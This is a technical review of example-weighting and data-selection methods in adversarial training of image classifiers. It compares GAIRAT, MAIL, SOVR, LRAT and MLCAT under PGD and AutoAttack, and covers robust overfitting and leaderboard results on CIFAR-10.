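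The method improves robustness to random noise. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, at the largest noise scale tested, the model withstood 80.62% of random perturbations, compared with 77.03% after PGD training. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, the figures were 67.12% and 58.99%, though MART reached 66.51%. These scores presumably exclude images the model misclassifies without noise, since at smaller scales they are well above clean accuracy. Accuracy under PGD-20 was much lower than after PGD training, at 32.53% versus 45.80% on CIFAR-10 and 17.26% versus 24.04% on CIFAR-100. Andi Zhang and colleagues accept this trade-off because the method targets typical perturbations instead of the worst ones. The attack also needs 100 steps per batch, compared with ten for the PGD baseline.

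The weights probably contribute little to these results. Removing them lowered the CIFAR-100 score with the larger network from 67.12% to 63.98%, but made almost no difference with a ResNet-18 (59.78% with weights and 59.83% without). Adding them to PGD training helped in some settings and hurt in others. The most striking difference was in FGSM training of the larger network on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.00% without the weights and 42.63% with them. But weights that differ by a fraction of a percent are unlikely to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and Andi Zhang and colleagues report no spread between runs. The run with weights may have avoided overfitting by chance.

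## Do weighted models withstand stronger attacks?

Under PGD, an attack that maximizes the cross-entropy loss, GAIRAT and MAIL were six to nine points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than standard adversarial training, which weights all examples equally. But under attacks that maximize a different loss, both methods were much less accurate than standard adversarial training.

### The logit-scaling attack

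In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) made one change to PGD. They multiplied the network's logits by a constant α before computing the loss that the attack maximizes. They used the constant only to generate the adversarial image.

GAIRAT was retrained with its published code on a WideResNet-32-10, using only the CIFAR-10 training images, and attacked with α = 10. The longer attack in this table uses five random starts of 40 steps each.

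| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | Longer PGD | Longer PGD, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly (FAT) | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT led standard training by seven points under ordinary PGD-20, but it trailed by about three when each model was judged by the worse of its scaled and unscaled PGD-20 results. The unscaled figures come from the methods' own papers, so part of each difference may come from comparing different networks. However, Hitaj and colleagues also varied the scaling factor α from 0.01 to 100, and GAIRAT did worst at α = 10, while the other two models did worst at α = 1, which is ordinary PGD.

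To see why scaling helps the attack, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \, \nabla_x (z_k - z_y).$$

Each wrong class pulls the image in the direction that would raise its logit above the true class's, with a strength equal to the wrong class's probability. Suppose the logits are (0.3, 0.2, 0), with the true class first. The probabilities are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, so the second class supplies only 55% of the total pull, even though it is much easier to reach than the third. Multiplying the logits by ten gives (3, 2, 0) and changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which raises the second class's share of the pull to 88%.

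This can change whether the attack increases or decreases a pixel's value. Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by up to 0.12, and each unit increase in that pixel raises the logit of the nearest rival class by 1 and lowers the logit of the other rival class by 2.

| Change to the pixel | Logits | Loss | Loss with logits × 10 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | 0.30, 0.08, 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.51 | Right |
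| 0 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 | Right |
| +0.12 | 0.30, 0.32, −0.24 | 0.96 | 0.80 | Wrong |

Ordinary PGD lowers the pixel because that raises the cross-entropy loss, and it ends at an altered image that the model still classifies correctly. That image is the true maximum of the loss, but the model gets it right because the loss is higher when two wrong classes score fairly close to the correct one than when a single wrong class narrowly beats it. With scaled logits, PGD starts from the clean image, raises the pixel instead, and finds an image that the model misclassifies.

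Hitaj and colleagues explain their result differently, writing that scaling gives the attack a stronger gradient and so restores a flow that GAIRAT's training had blocked. The gradient in the example does grow, from −0.22 to 1.89. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves a pixel equally far whether the gradient is tiny or huge. Size matters only when rounding turns the gradient into zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a defence with very large logits, and fixed it by dividing the logits. Attacking GAIRAT requires multiplying them instead, which suggests that scaling helps by changing the gradient's direction rather than its strength.

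The direction of the gradient also explains why 200 very fine steps of PGD hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, since taking more steps up a misleading loss doesn't help. But multiplying the logits by ten weakens the attack on the standard and friendly models, probably because their logits are presumably larger and the multiplication causes rounding errors.

### AutoAttack on six methods

Hitaj and colleagues had not yet run AutoAttack, which includes a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, ran it on a PreActResNet-18 trained in six ways on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. They trained each model three times. The C&W attack again climbs the difference between logits. (They count MMA, with its per-image limits, as a related method.)

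| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | C&W, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 81.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| MART | 78.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 46.9% |
| MMA | 85.5% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 37.2% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 55.0% | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| EWAT | 82.8% | 52.3% | 50.4% | 48.2% |

GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD by seven points, but its accuracy drops by 24 points under AutoAttack, compared with 4.5 for the model with equal weights. GAIRAT and MAIL lose robustness without gaining clean accuracy, which is also lower than with equal weights. EWAT's lead of 0.2 points is well within the spread between its runs. EWAT also has the mildest weights of the four methods, because it adds its entropy weight to a constant 1, so no image counts for less than an unweighted one before any rescaling.

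PGD fails against GAIRAT because it takes the gradient of the wrong loss function, although GAIRAT's logits have usable gradients. Kanai and colleagues instead attribute the weighted methods' apparent robustness to obscured gradients. They found that SPSA, an attack that estimates a direction from the network's outputs rather than computing gradients, cut GAIRAT's accuracy to 47.4%, far below the PGD figure. But C&W computes gradients in the ordinary way and lowers GAIRAT's accuracy even further. MMA, by contrast, withstands both PGD and C&W, and only AutoAttack reveals its weakness, so the choice of loss can't fully explain its apparent robustness.

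On other data the damage is similar for three of the methods and absent for two:

| Method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| MART | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| MMA | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| EWAT | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |

MART and EWAT beat equal weights on SVHN by one to two points. MART's rank also depends on who trains the baseline. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports AutoAttack results for the same WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10: 49.11% for MART, 46.26% for standard training and 51.75% for TRADES. The two papers' MART results are close, but their standard training results differ by more than five points, which is larger than the gap between MART and standard training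 in either paper.

The comparison may be unfair to GAIRAT and MAIL because Kanai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on the test set. PGD accuracy is a poor guide to the real robustness of these methods, so this rule could have selected a poor checkpoint. That seems unlikely to account for a ten-point difference, though, and Hitaj and colleagues found results in the same direction.

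### Where the margins went

Kanai and colleagues examined the logit margins of the 50,000 perturbed training images to find the cause. After standard adversarial training, the histogram of margins has two peaks, one at large margins and one near zero, close to the decision boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL are meant to help with the images in the second group.

After training with GAIRAT or MAIL, the margins form one sharp peak near zero. The hard images' margins have stayed there, and the easy images' margins have fallen to the same level. At the last epoch, the average margin is 3.66 with equal weights, 3.46 for MART, 2.25 for EWAT, 0.26 for GAIRAT, 0.03 for MAIL and −0.56 for MMA.

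This is unsurprising given the weight formulas. In these runs GAIRAT used λ = 3, which moves the midpoint of its weights to eight attack steps. Even so, an image that survives all ten steps gets a weight of only 0.018 before rescaling. Once the model resists the attack on an image, training hardly pushes that image's margin any higher. If the margin later shrinks, the weight rises again, but only until the image is barely safe from the PGD attack used in training.

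It also explains why PGD overestimates the robustness of these models. When all the logits are close together, the wrong classes have similar probabilities and their pulls partly cancel, as in the one-pixel example. Kanai and colleagues found that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was smallest for GAIRAT and second smallest for MAIL. They attribute PGD's failure to the gradient's small size, but the same objection applies as before, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Cancellation would produce both the small gradient and the wrong direction.

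A margin alone can't measure robustness, because it grows with the scale of the logits. What counts is the margin relative to how fast the logits can change. Suppose that logit $k$ changes by at most $L_k \epsilon$ when the perturbation stays within the limit. Then no permitted perturbation can change a correct prediction if

$$z_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x) \; \ge \; \big(\max_k L_k + L_y\big)\,\epsilon .$$

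For instance, if no logit can move by more than 0.5 within the limit, a margin of 1 is enough. Nobody can compute $L_k$ exactly for a network of this size, so Kanai and colleagues used the size of each logit's gradient at the image itself. This ignores steeper gradients elsewhere in the box, so it guarantees nothing, but it works well as an estimate. Most of the weighted methods leave more images short of the required margin than standard training does, and methods with many such test images have low accuracy under AutoAttack. EWAT's average margin is clearly smaller than that of standard training, but EWAT doesn't consistently do worse by this measure. This fits its AutoAttack results better than the raw margins do.

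### Changing the loss instead of the weight

If extra weight doesn't widen the margins of hard images, perhaps another loss can. Kanai and colleagues propose the *one-vs-the-rest* loss, which treats a ten-class problem as ten separate yes-or-no questions:

$$L_{\mathrm{OVR}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-z_y}\big) + \sum_{k \ne y} \log\big(1 + e^{z_k}\big).$$

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. This loss compares each logit with zero, so the true class's logit has to be well above zero and every other logit well below it.

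Their argument that this widens margins uses a toy problem. Take a single image with $K$ classes, and let its logits move freely down the gradient of the loss, all starting from zero. The wrong classes then stay equal to one another, and one number, the margin $m$, describes the whole state. If the loss has weight $w$, the margin grows at these rates:

$$\text{cross-entropy: } \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{wK}{e^{m} + K - 1}, \qquad \text{one-vs-the-rest: } \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{2w}{1 + e^{m/2}} .$$

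Under cross-entropy, the growth rate of the margin $m$ decays like $e^{-m}$, so $m \approx \log(wKt)$ for large $m$. Under the other loss, the true logit is at $m/2$ and the rest are at $-m/2$, so the penalty on each decays only like $e^{-m/2}$, which gives $m \approx 2\log(wt)$. The ratio of the second margin to the first therefore tends to 2 as $t$ grows, whatever the weights and the number of classes.

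The weight sits inside a logarithm, so ten times the weight adds only about 2.3 to the margin. This is the same effect that made a weight of 256 equivalent to 5.5 units of margin in ordinary training. Solving the equations for ten classes shows how slowly the limit arrives:

| Time $t$ | Cross-entropy, $w = 1$ | Cross-entropy, $w = 10$ | One-vs-the-rest, $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
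| 1,000 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 13.8 | 16.1 | 23.0 |

A large weight has a larger effect than the change of loss early on, but a smaller one later. The ratio between the first and last columns is still only 1.67 at the end.

The result from the toy problem might not have carried over to real training, where all images share one network and their logits can't move freely. Kanai and colleagues checked by training on CIFAR-10 with the new loss for every image. The average margin was 1.87 times as large as with cross-entropy on the PreActResNet-18 and 1.78 times as large on the WideResNet. It was 1.76 times as large on SVHN and 1.56 times as large on CIFAR-100.

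Using the new loss for every image turned out to overfit. Their method, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest), uses it only for the hard ones:

1. Attack the batch with PGD as usual.
2. Compute each perturbed copy's logit margin.
3. Take the 40% of copies with the smallest margins and give them the one-vs-the-rest loss, multiplied by 0.4.
4. Give the others ordinary cross-entropy, and update the parameters on the sum.

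The method needs no extra attacks, and sorting a batch adds almost no computation. The percentage and the multiplier vary with the dataset (20% and 0.2 on SVHN, 50% and 0.6 on CIFAR-100). As Kanai and colleagues raised the percentage, margins on the training images grew, but so did the gap between training and test robust accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at 40%.

With the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SOVR reached 49.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for equal weights. Its clean accuracy was 81.9%. The logits' gradients were about as large as after standard training, so larger logits alone don't explain the wider margins. Under PGD-100, SOVR scored only 50.9%, below equal weights and far below GAIRAT, so testing with PGD alone would have hidden its improvement over equal weights.

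The next table gives AutoAttack results for SOVR alone and with the TRADES penalty. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the network's parameters during training.

| Setting | Equal weights | TRADES | SOVR | SOVR with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 48.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 52.9% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 45.6% | 49.4% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
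| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 23.7% | 23.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 55.0% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, a million synthetic images | 59.3% | 60.1% | 60.9% | 60.9% |

SOVR beats equal weights in every row, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Its advantage over TRADES, which treats all images alike, is mostly under a point, and TRADES is better on SVHN. SOVR's two settings were tuned on the PreActResNet-18, while GAIRAT, MAIL and MART ran with settings from their published code, which could explain some of SOVR's lead over them. Still, SOVR singles out much the same images as the weighting methods do and doesn't collapse, so special attention to hard images can't be the cause of GAIRAT's collapse. The small weight GAIRAT gives to easy images is a more likely cause.

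### Local reweighting

In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that models weighted using PGD can be weak against other attacks because an image that is safe from PGD may be vulnerable to C&W. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by vulnerability to each attack and found that the 10,000 most vulnerable images under PGD were not the same as those under C&W.

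That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gao and colleagues measured vulnerability differently for the two attacks. For PGD they used the true class's probability, and for C&W they used that probability minus the largest probability of any wrong class. Two measures can rank the same copies differently, so part of the mismatch may come from the measures rather than the attacks. If a mismatch between attacks were the problem, training GAIRAT against C&W instead of PGD should have fixed it, but the model was still weak against C&W. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the step count, which they think suits only PGD. Generally small margins would explain it just as well.

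Their method, LRAT (locally reweighted adversarial training), attacks every image with both PGD and C&W. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[C - \textstyle\sum_j w_{ij}\big]_+ L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_j w_{ij} \, L\big(f_\theta(x'_{ij}), y_i\big) \Big), \qquad w_{ij} = 2\sqrt{1 - V_{ij}} ,$$

where $x'_{ij}$ is the copy from attack $j$ and $V_{ij}$ is the measure of safety for that attack. The first term is a floor. If an image's weights add up to less than $C$, which is 0.1, the clean image receives the difference, so no image drops out of training.

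The formula reweights between images as well as within each image's set of copies, although Gao and colleagues say it does only the latter. Suppose for simplicity that PGD and C&W produce the same copy. For the earlier invented image that the model gets wrong before any attack, the two weights add up to 4.6. For the image on which the attack never fools the model, they add up to 2.0. The first image counts 2.3 times as much as the second, compared with about 22,000 times as much under GAIRAT with λ = 0. The floor should hardly ever apply, because with these settings the weights fall below 0.1 only when the true class's probability on the perturbed copies reaches about 99.95%.

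| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| LRAT | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

LRAT avoids GAIRAT's collapse but gains nothing over equal weights under AutoAttack, even though it requires a second attack on every image. The results are similar on SVHN (47.65% against 47.84%) and with the TRADES penalty (48.24% against 48.15%). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor and advise simulating several attacks in training.

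Their ablation is more informative than their main result. Training on the PGD copies alone, with the mild weights from the formula, gave 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. That version has no second attack and no floor, so by their account misleading weights should hurt it just as they hurt GAIRAT, yet it scored 15 points higher than GAIRAT. About four-fifths of the training images in their GAIRAT model had weights below 0.2, which seems to explain most of the gap. Smaller differences in the ablation, such as the 0.8 points that the floor appears to add, are less reliable because the reported spread comes from repeating the attacks on a trained model, not from repeating the training.

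### The most robust models in 2026

The best results on CIFAR-10 come from training with synthetic images rather than from weighting examples. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under the best attack known against each one, and its top model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained this model, a WideResNet-94-16, with 300 million synthetic images. Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same trained network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation reduces its accuracy to 73.10%.

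Both entries date from 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel found nothing newer among the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at this limit, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the network from Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. There may be better models that nobody has submitted.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe their training recipe in detail, and it has no example weights. It uses the TRADES objective with β = 5, PGD-10, label smoothing and weight averaging, all several years old, but at a new scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of data. They then used the formulas to decide how to allocate a larger compute budget.

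Other RobustBench entries partly separate the effects of size and data. The first three rows come from one paper and the next two from another.

| Network | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million, from a better generator | 67.31% |
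| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, from a better generator | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% |

With the same number of synthetic images, the WideResNet-70-16 scores 7.6 points higher than the smallest network. Better images seem to add about four points, even when there are fewer of them, although the second paper may have changed other things too. By comparison, SOVR added 1.6 points to plain adversarial training when both used a million synthetic images.

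The weighted models on the leaderboard are much lower down, and the two best known, GAIRAT and MART, also use extra data. GAIRAT scores 59.64% and MART 56.29%. The 2019 model that introduced this use of extra unlabelled images scores 59.53% with equal weights and the same architecture as GAIRAT, a WideResNet-28-10. The weighting therefore adds about a tenth of a point, and GAIRAT's entry was attacked at a slightly smaller limit. GAIRAT doesn't collapse here, as it does when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Perhaps the extra images make up for the ones given little weight, but nobody seems to have tested this.

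AutoAttack results are also available for two methods from the section on perturbed copies, friendly training and MMA. A WideResNet-34-10 with friendly training scores 53.51%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, so friendly training keeps its small gain. MMA scores 41.44%, nearly six points less than under its own set of PGD attacks.

Selection does somewhat better than weighting. Among models trained without extra or synthetic data, the highest entry is *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024), with 58.09% on a WideResNet-34-20. The second-highest has 58.04% on the smaller WideResNet-34-10. Data filtering reaches only 57.30% on that network, so filtering is probably not the reason it ranks first.

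More data and larger networks will not raise accuracy under attack indefinitely. The formulas that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted level off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. In a small trial, people also agreed with the original labels of perturbed images only about 90% of the time, because some perturbations within 8/255 change what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress toward 90% will have to come from more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

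## Do hard examples or easy ones do the harm?

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. If particular training images cause it, a method that selects or weights examples should avoid emphasising them. Two papers disagree about which images these are. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) attributes robust overfitting to small-loss examples, the perturbed copies that the current model already handles well. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to hard examples, the images that a model gets wrong through much of training.

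### Dropping images by their current loss

Yu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255. At small limits, the network showed no robust overfitting, and nearly all the perturbed training images had small losses. At large limits, the network overfitted, and the images had a mixture of small and large losses.

Large-loss copies are numerous only when overfitting occurs, so Yu and colleagues tested whether they cause it. They trained at 8/255 and left out copies whose loss fell in a chosen range. Leaving out small-loss copies from the beginning of training prevented overfitting, but leaving out large-loss copies from about epoch 100, when the learning rate first falls, did not. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and with a larger network.

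Yu and colleagues then split the small-loss copies into those from images whose losses were already small before the learning rate fell and those from images whose losses shrank only afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. The researchers suggest that as the network grows more robust, some attacks become too weak to teach it anything, and that training on these copies then does damage.

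### MLCAT

Dropping images shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues prefer to keep the small-loss copies and raise their loss. Their method, MLCAT (minimum loss constrained adversarial training), attacks a batch as usual and compares each copy's loss with a threshold. Copies above the threshold contribute their ordinary loss. The method has two versions, which differ in how they raise the loss of copies below the threshold.

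The first version, loss scaling, multiplies a small loss $\ell$ by $\ell_{\min}/\ell$, where $\ell_{\min}$ is the threshold. Taken literally, this makes every small loss equal to the constant $\ell_{\min}$, which has no gradient. In practice the factor weights the gradient, most heavily for the easiest copies. The pull is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the true class's logit, which is $1 - p_y$ without scaling. At the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.5, the six invented images from the section on weighting would count as follows.

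| Image | Loss | Factor | Pull before | Pull after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 3.00 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fooled at step 4 | 1.90 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fooled at step 5 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fooled at step 6 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Fooled at step 10 | 0.92 | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Never fooled | 0.22 | 6.72 | 0.20 | 1.34 |

An image's influence on training normally shrinks as the model's confidence in classifying it grows, but here it rises towards 1.5. Yu and colleagues compare this to using a larger learning rate for the easy images, which keeps the network from converging on them.

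The second version of MLCAT uses weight perturbation. Before each update, it shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the total loss on the small-loss copies, then computes those copies' loss at the shifted weights. The older method AWP does this for all copies, so this version is in effect AWP with a selection rule.

These are the results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the best checkpoint and then at the last:

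| Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29% / 44.43% | 47.99% / 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% / 56.87% | 28.12% / 26.93% |
| AWP | 55.54% / 54.64% | 49.94% / 49.69% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% / 57.65% | 50.70% / 50.32% |

Loss scaling performs very well against PGD but far worse against AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the weakness that the logit-scaling attack exposed in GAIRAT, and say they built this version only to verify the cause of robust overfitting. It is weak evidence for that cause, because a model whose robust accuracy peaks at 28% has much less accuracy to lose to overfitting. It also shows that a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack doesn't require extra weight on hard images, since loss scaling puts the extra weight on easy ones.

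Weight perturbation works, and its clean accuracy is as good as that of standard training (84.1% against 82.11% at the best checkpoint). But most of the gain comes from AWP, which cuts the fall in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 0.25 without selecting any examples. Selection adds 0.8 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where the loss threshold is 4.0, there is hardly any selection, because a loss below 4.0 only requires the true class to have a probability above 1.8%, and guessing among 100 classes gives 1%.

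As Yu and colleagues raised the threshold, the gap between the best and last checkpoints steadily narrowed. Robust accuracy improved up to a threshold of 1.5 and then fell, and at high thresholds training could break down. In another test they reversed the method and lowered the loss of small-loss copies. For loss scaling, this means multiplying by $\ell/\ell_{\min}$, so the invented image on which the attack never fools the model would get a weight of 0.15 instead of 6.72. Overfitting continued and robustness got worse.

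This last result is surprising given the first experiment, in which giving the same copies zero weight ended the overfitting. One possible explanation comes from the theory of importance weighting, in which a small weight only delays the fitting of an example, while a weight of zero prevents it.

### Dropping images by their difficulty over the whole run

Lee and colleagues ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a model got them wrong over the first 90 epochs. They then continued training without either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images, and lowered the learning rate ten epochs later. They tested a WideResNet-28-10 with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack that adjusts its own starting points.

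| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.6 points even though the network finished training on a fifth less data. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so the network does learn something from the hard images.

The gain is modest but appears under the stronger attack, the reverse of GAIRAT's pattern. When Lee and colleagues dropped only the hardest 10%, accuracy under PGD fell from 56.44% to 56.18%, while accuracy under the adaptive attack rose from 51.80% to 52.56%. The same pruning gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and almost nothing on STL-10, another set of small photographs. It gained 5.7 points on SVHN, but from a baseline of only 35.20%. On CIFAR-10, the benefit peaked when they dropped about 20% of the images. It shrank at smaller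 perturbation limits and disappeared at 2/255.

A further experiment gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. By the end of training, this had lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points (from 46.07% to 45.67%), so the true labels were hardly more useful for robustness than random ones. Dropping the images instead raised robust accuracy to 48.81%.

### Why an attack makes hard images harder still

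Lee and colleagues give a theorem about a linear classifier with two classes. Take a hard image at distance $d_1$ from the decision boundary and an easy one at a larger distance $d_2$, both on the correct side. They measure difficulty by the size of the gradient that an image contributes to the parameter update. If all inputs have about the same length, this is proportional to $1/(1+e^{d})$. An attack moves both images a distance ε towards the boundary, so the gap in difficulty becomes

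$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d_1-\epsilon}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{d_2-\epsilon}} .$$

The theorem says that this gap is wider than without an attack, and keeps widening with ε, as long as ε is below $(d_1+d_2)/2$. With distances of 1 and 4, for example:

| Attack | Hard image | Easy image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| ε = 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| ε = 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The function $1/(1+e^{d})$ is nearly flat far from the boundary and steep close to it, so the same shift affects the hard image much more. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. As they raised the training limit from 0 to 8/255, the average prediction error grew considerably on the 10,000 hardest images and barely changed on the 10,000 easiest.

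The theorem explains why a strong attack separates hard images from easy ones, but not why fitting the hard ones should lower accuracy on other images. To explain this, Lee and colleagues add a second model, in which ordinary images have a feature that survives attack. Hard images have only fragile features and a "memorization feature", which identifies them in training but is unreliable on new images. They prove that adding hard images to the training set lowers robust accuracy on both kinds of test image.

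The experiments are better evidence for that conclusion than the proof, because much of the conclusion is built into the proof's assumptions. For ordinary test images, the proof also depends on the classifier having a nonzero constant term. Hard images shift weight away from the robust feature, so the constant has relatively more influence and makes some predictions wrong. If the constant were zero, the number of hard images would not affect accuracy on ordinary ones.

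### Memorising hard images

A network has memorised an image if it classifies the image correctly only because the image was in its training set. Lee and colleagues tested this by training one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another on everything except the 5,000 hardest images. The first reached almost 100% robust accuracy on those images, and the second got about 0%. For the 5,000 easiest images, the network that had never seen them still did well. (The contrast owes something to the way they chose the images, since the hardest are by definition those that a model keeps getting wrong.)

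They also found that memorisation coincides with robust overfitting. In a longer run, after the learning rate fell at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise just as robust accuracy on test images began to drop. Robust accuracy on the easy training images did not change.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) linked overfitting to hard training images in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked images by average loss across all epochs and divided them into ten groups. Early in training, the loss of the easiest group fell fastest. Late in training, the losses of harder groups fell fastest while robust error on test images rose. In a separate test, a ResNet-18 trained only on the 10,000 easiest images did not overfit, one trained on 10,000 random images did, and one trained on the 10,000 hardest failed to become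 robust.

Some of the hardest images are ambiguous or mislabelled, which may help explain why memorising them does damage. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, whose networks memorised random labels, argue that the ordinary training target is partly wrong because it assigns full certainty to the true class. That certainty isn't justified when an image lies close to a decision boundary and an attack has pushed it towards another class, so the target acts like label noise. They attribute robust overfitting to memorising such targets.

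### How much of the data can training do without?

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, measured each image's *learning stability*, the share of epochs in which the model classified its perturbed copy correctly. They call images with low stability "low-quality", though a check by eye found that most are not simply mislabelled. The ranking of images by stability hardly depended on the random seed, the training method or the network. They then removed more and more images, training a PreActResNet-18 from scratch each time.

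Discarding the least stable 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point. Removing random images reduced robustness quickly. On CIFAR-10, discarding about 30% of the images, least stable first, eliminated robust overfitting in PGD training, while TRADES required discarding about 50%. Robust overfitting usually remained prominent when images were removed at random.

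Chengyu Dong and colleagues warn against removing examples as a training method, because it lowers clean accuracy. In ordinary training, the less stable half of CIFAR-10 produces a more accurate network than the more stable half. So an image that doesn't help robustness can still improve clean accuracy.

*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces EasyCore, a method that keeps only easy images. It trains a network once without attacks, measures how sensitive each image's loss is to changes in its pixels, averaged over epochs, and selects the images with the lowest sensitivity. With TRADES on a ResNet-18, training on 60% of CIFAR-10 chosen this way gave 48.01% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.27% for a random 60%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 25.53% and 22.40%, and clean accuracy was higher too. But with 40% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, random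 selection did better (52.76% against 51.66%).

In their adversarial-training tests, Ramesh and colleagues compare subsets only with other subsets of the same size, and they attack only with PGD. The results show that an easy image is often worth more than a random one when there is room for only so many, but not whether the hard images do harm. They do compare EasyCore with the full CIFAR-10 training set for networks trained without attacks and tested at a tenth of the usual limit. There, leaving out the hardest 40% of the images made the network more robust on easy images. (Their largest reported gain over other subsets, seven points, comes from the same kind of test.)

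### Less weight on atypical images

Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, keep every image but give atypical ones less weight when perturbed and more when clean. Their method, MeoW, stores 2,048 prototypes, which are points in the network's feature space. If $d$ is an image's distance from the nearest prototype, its perturbed copy gets the weight $e^{-d/10}$ and its clean version gets $e^{d/10}$. At a distance of 5, these are 0.61 and 1.65. The network can thus learn unusual images in their clean form, where they help, with less emphasis on defending them.

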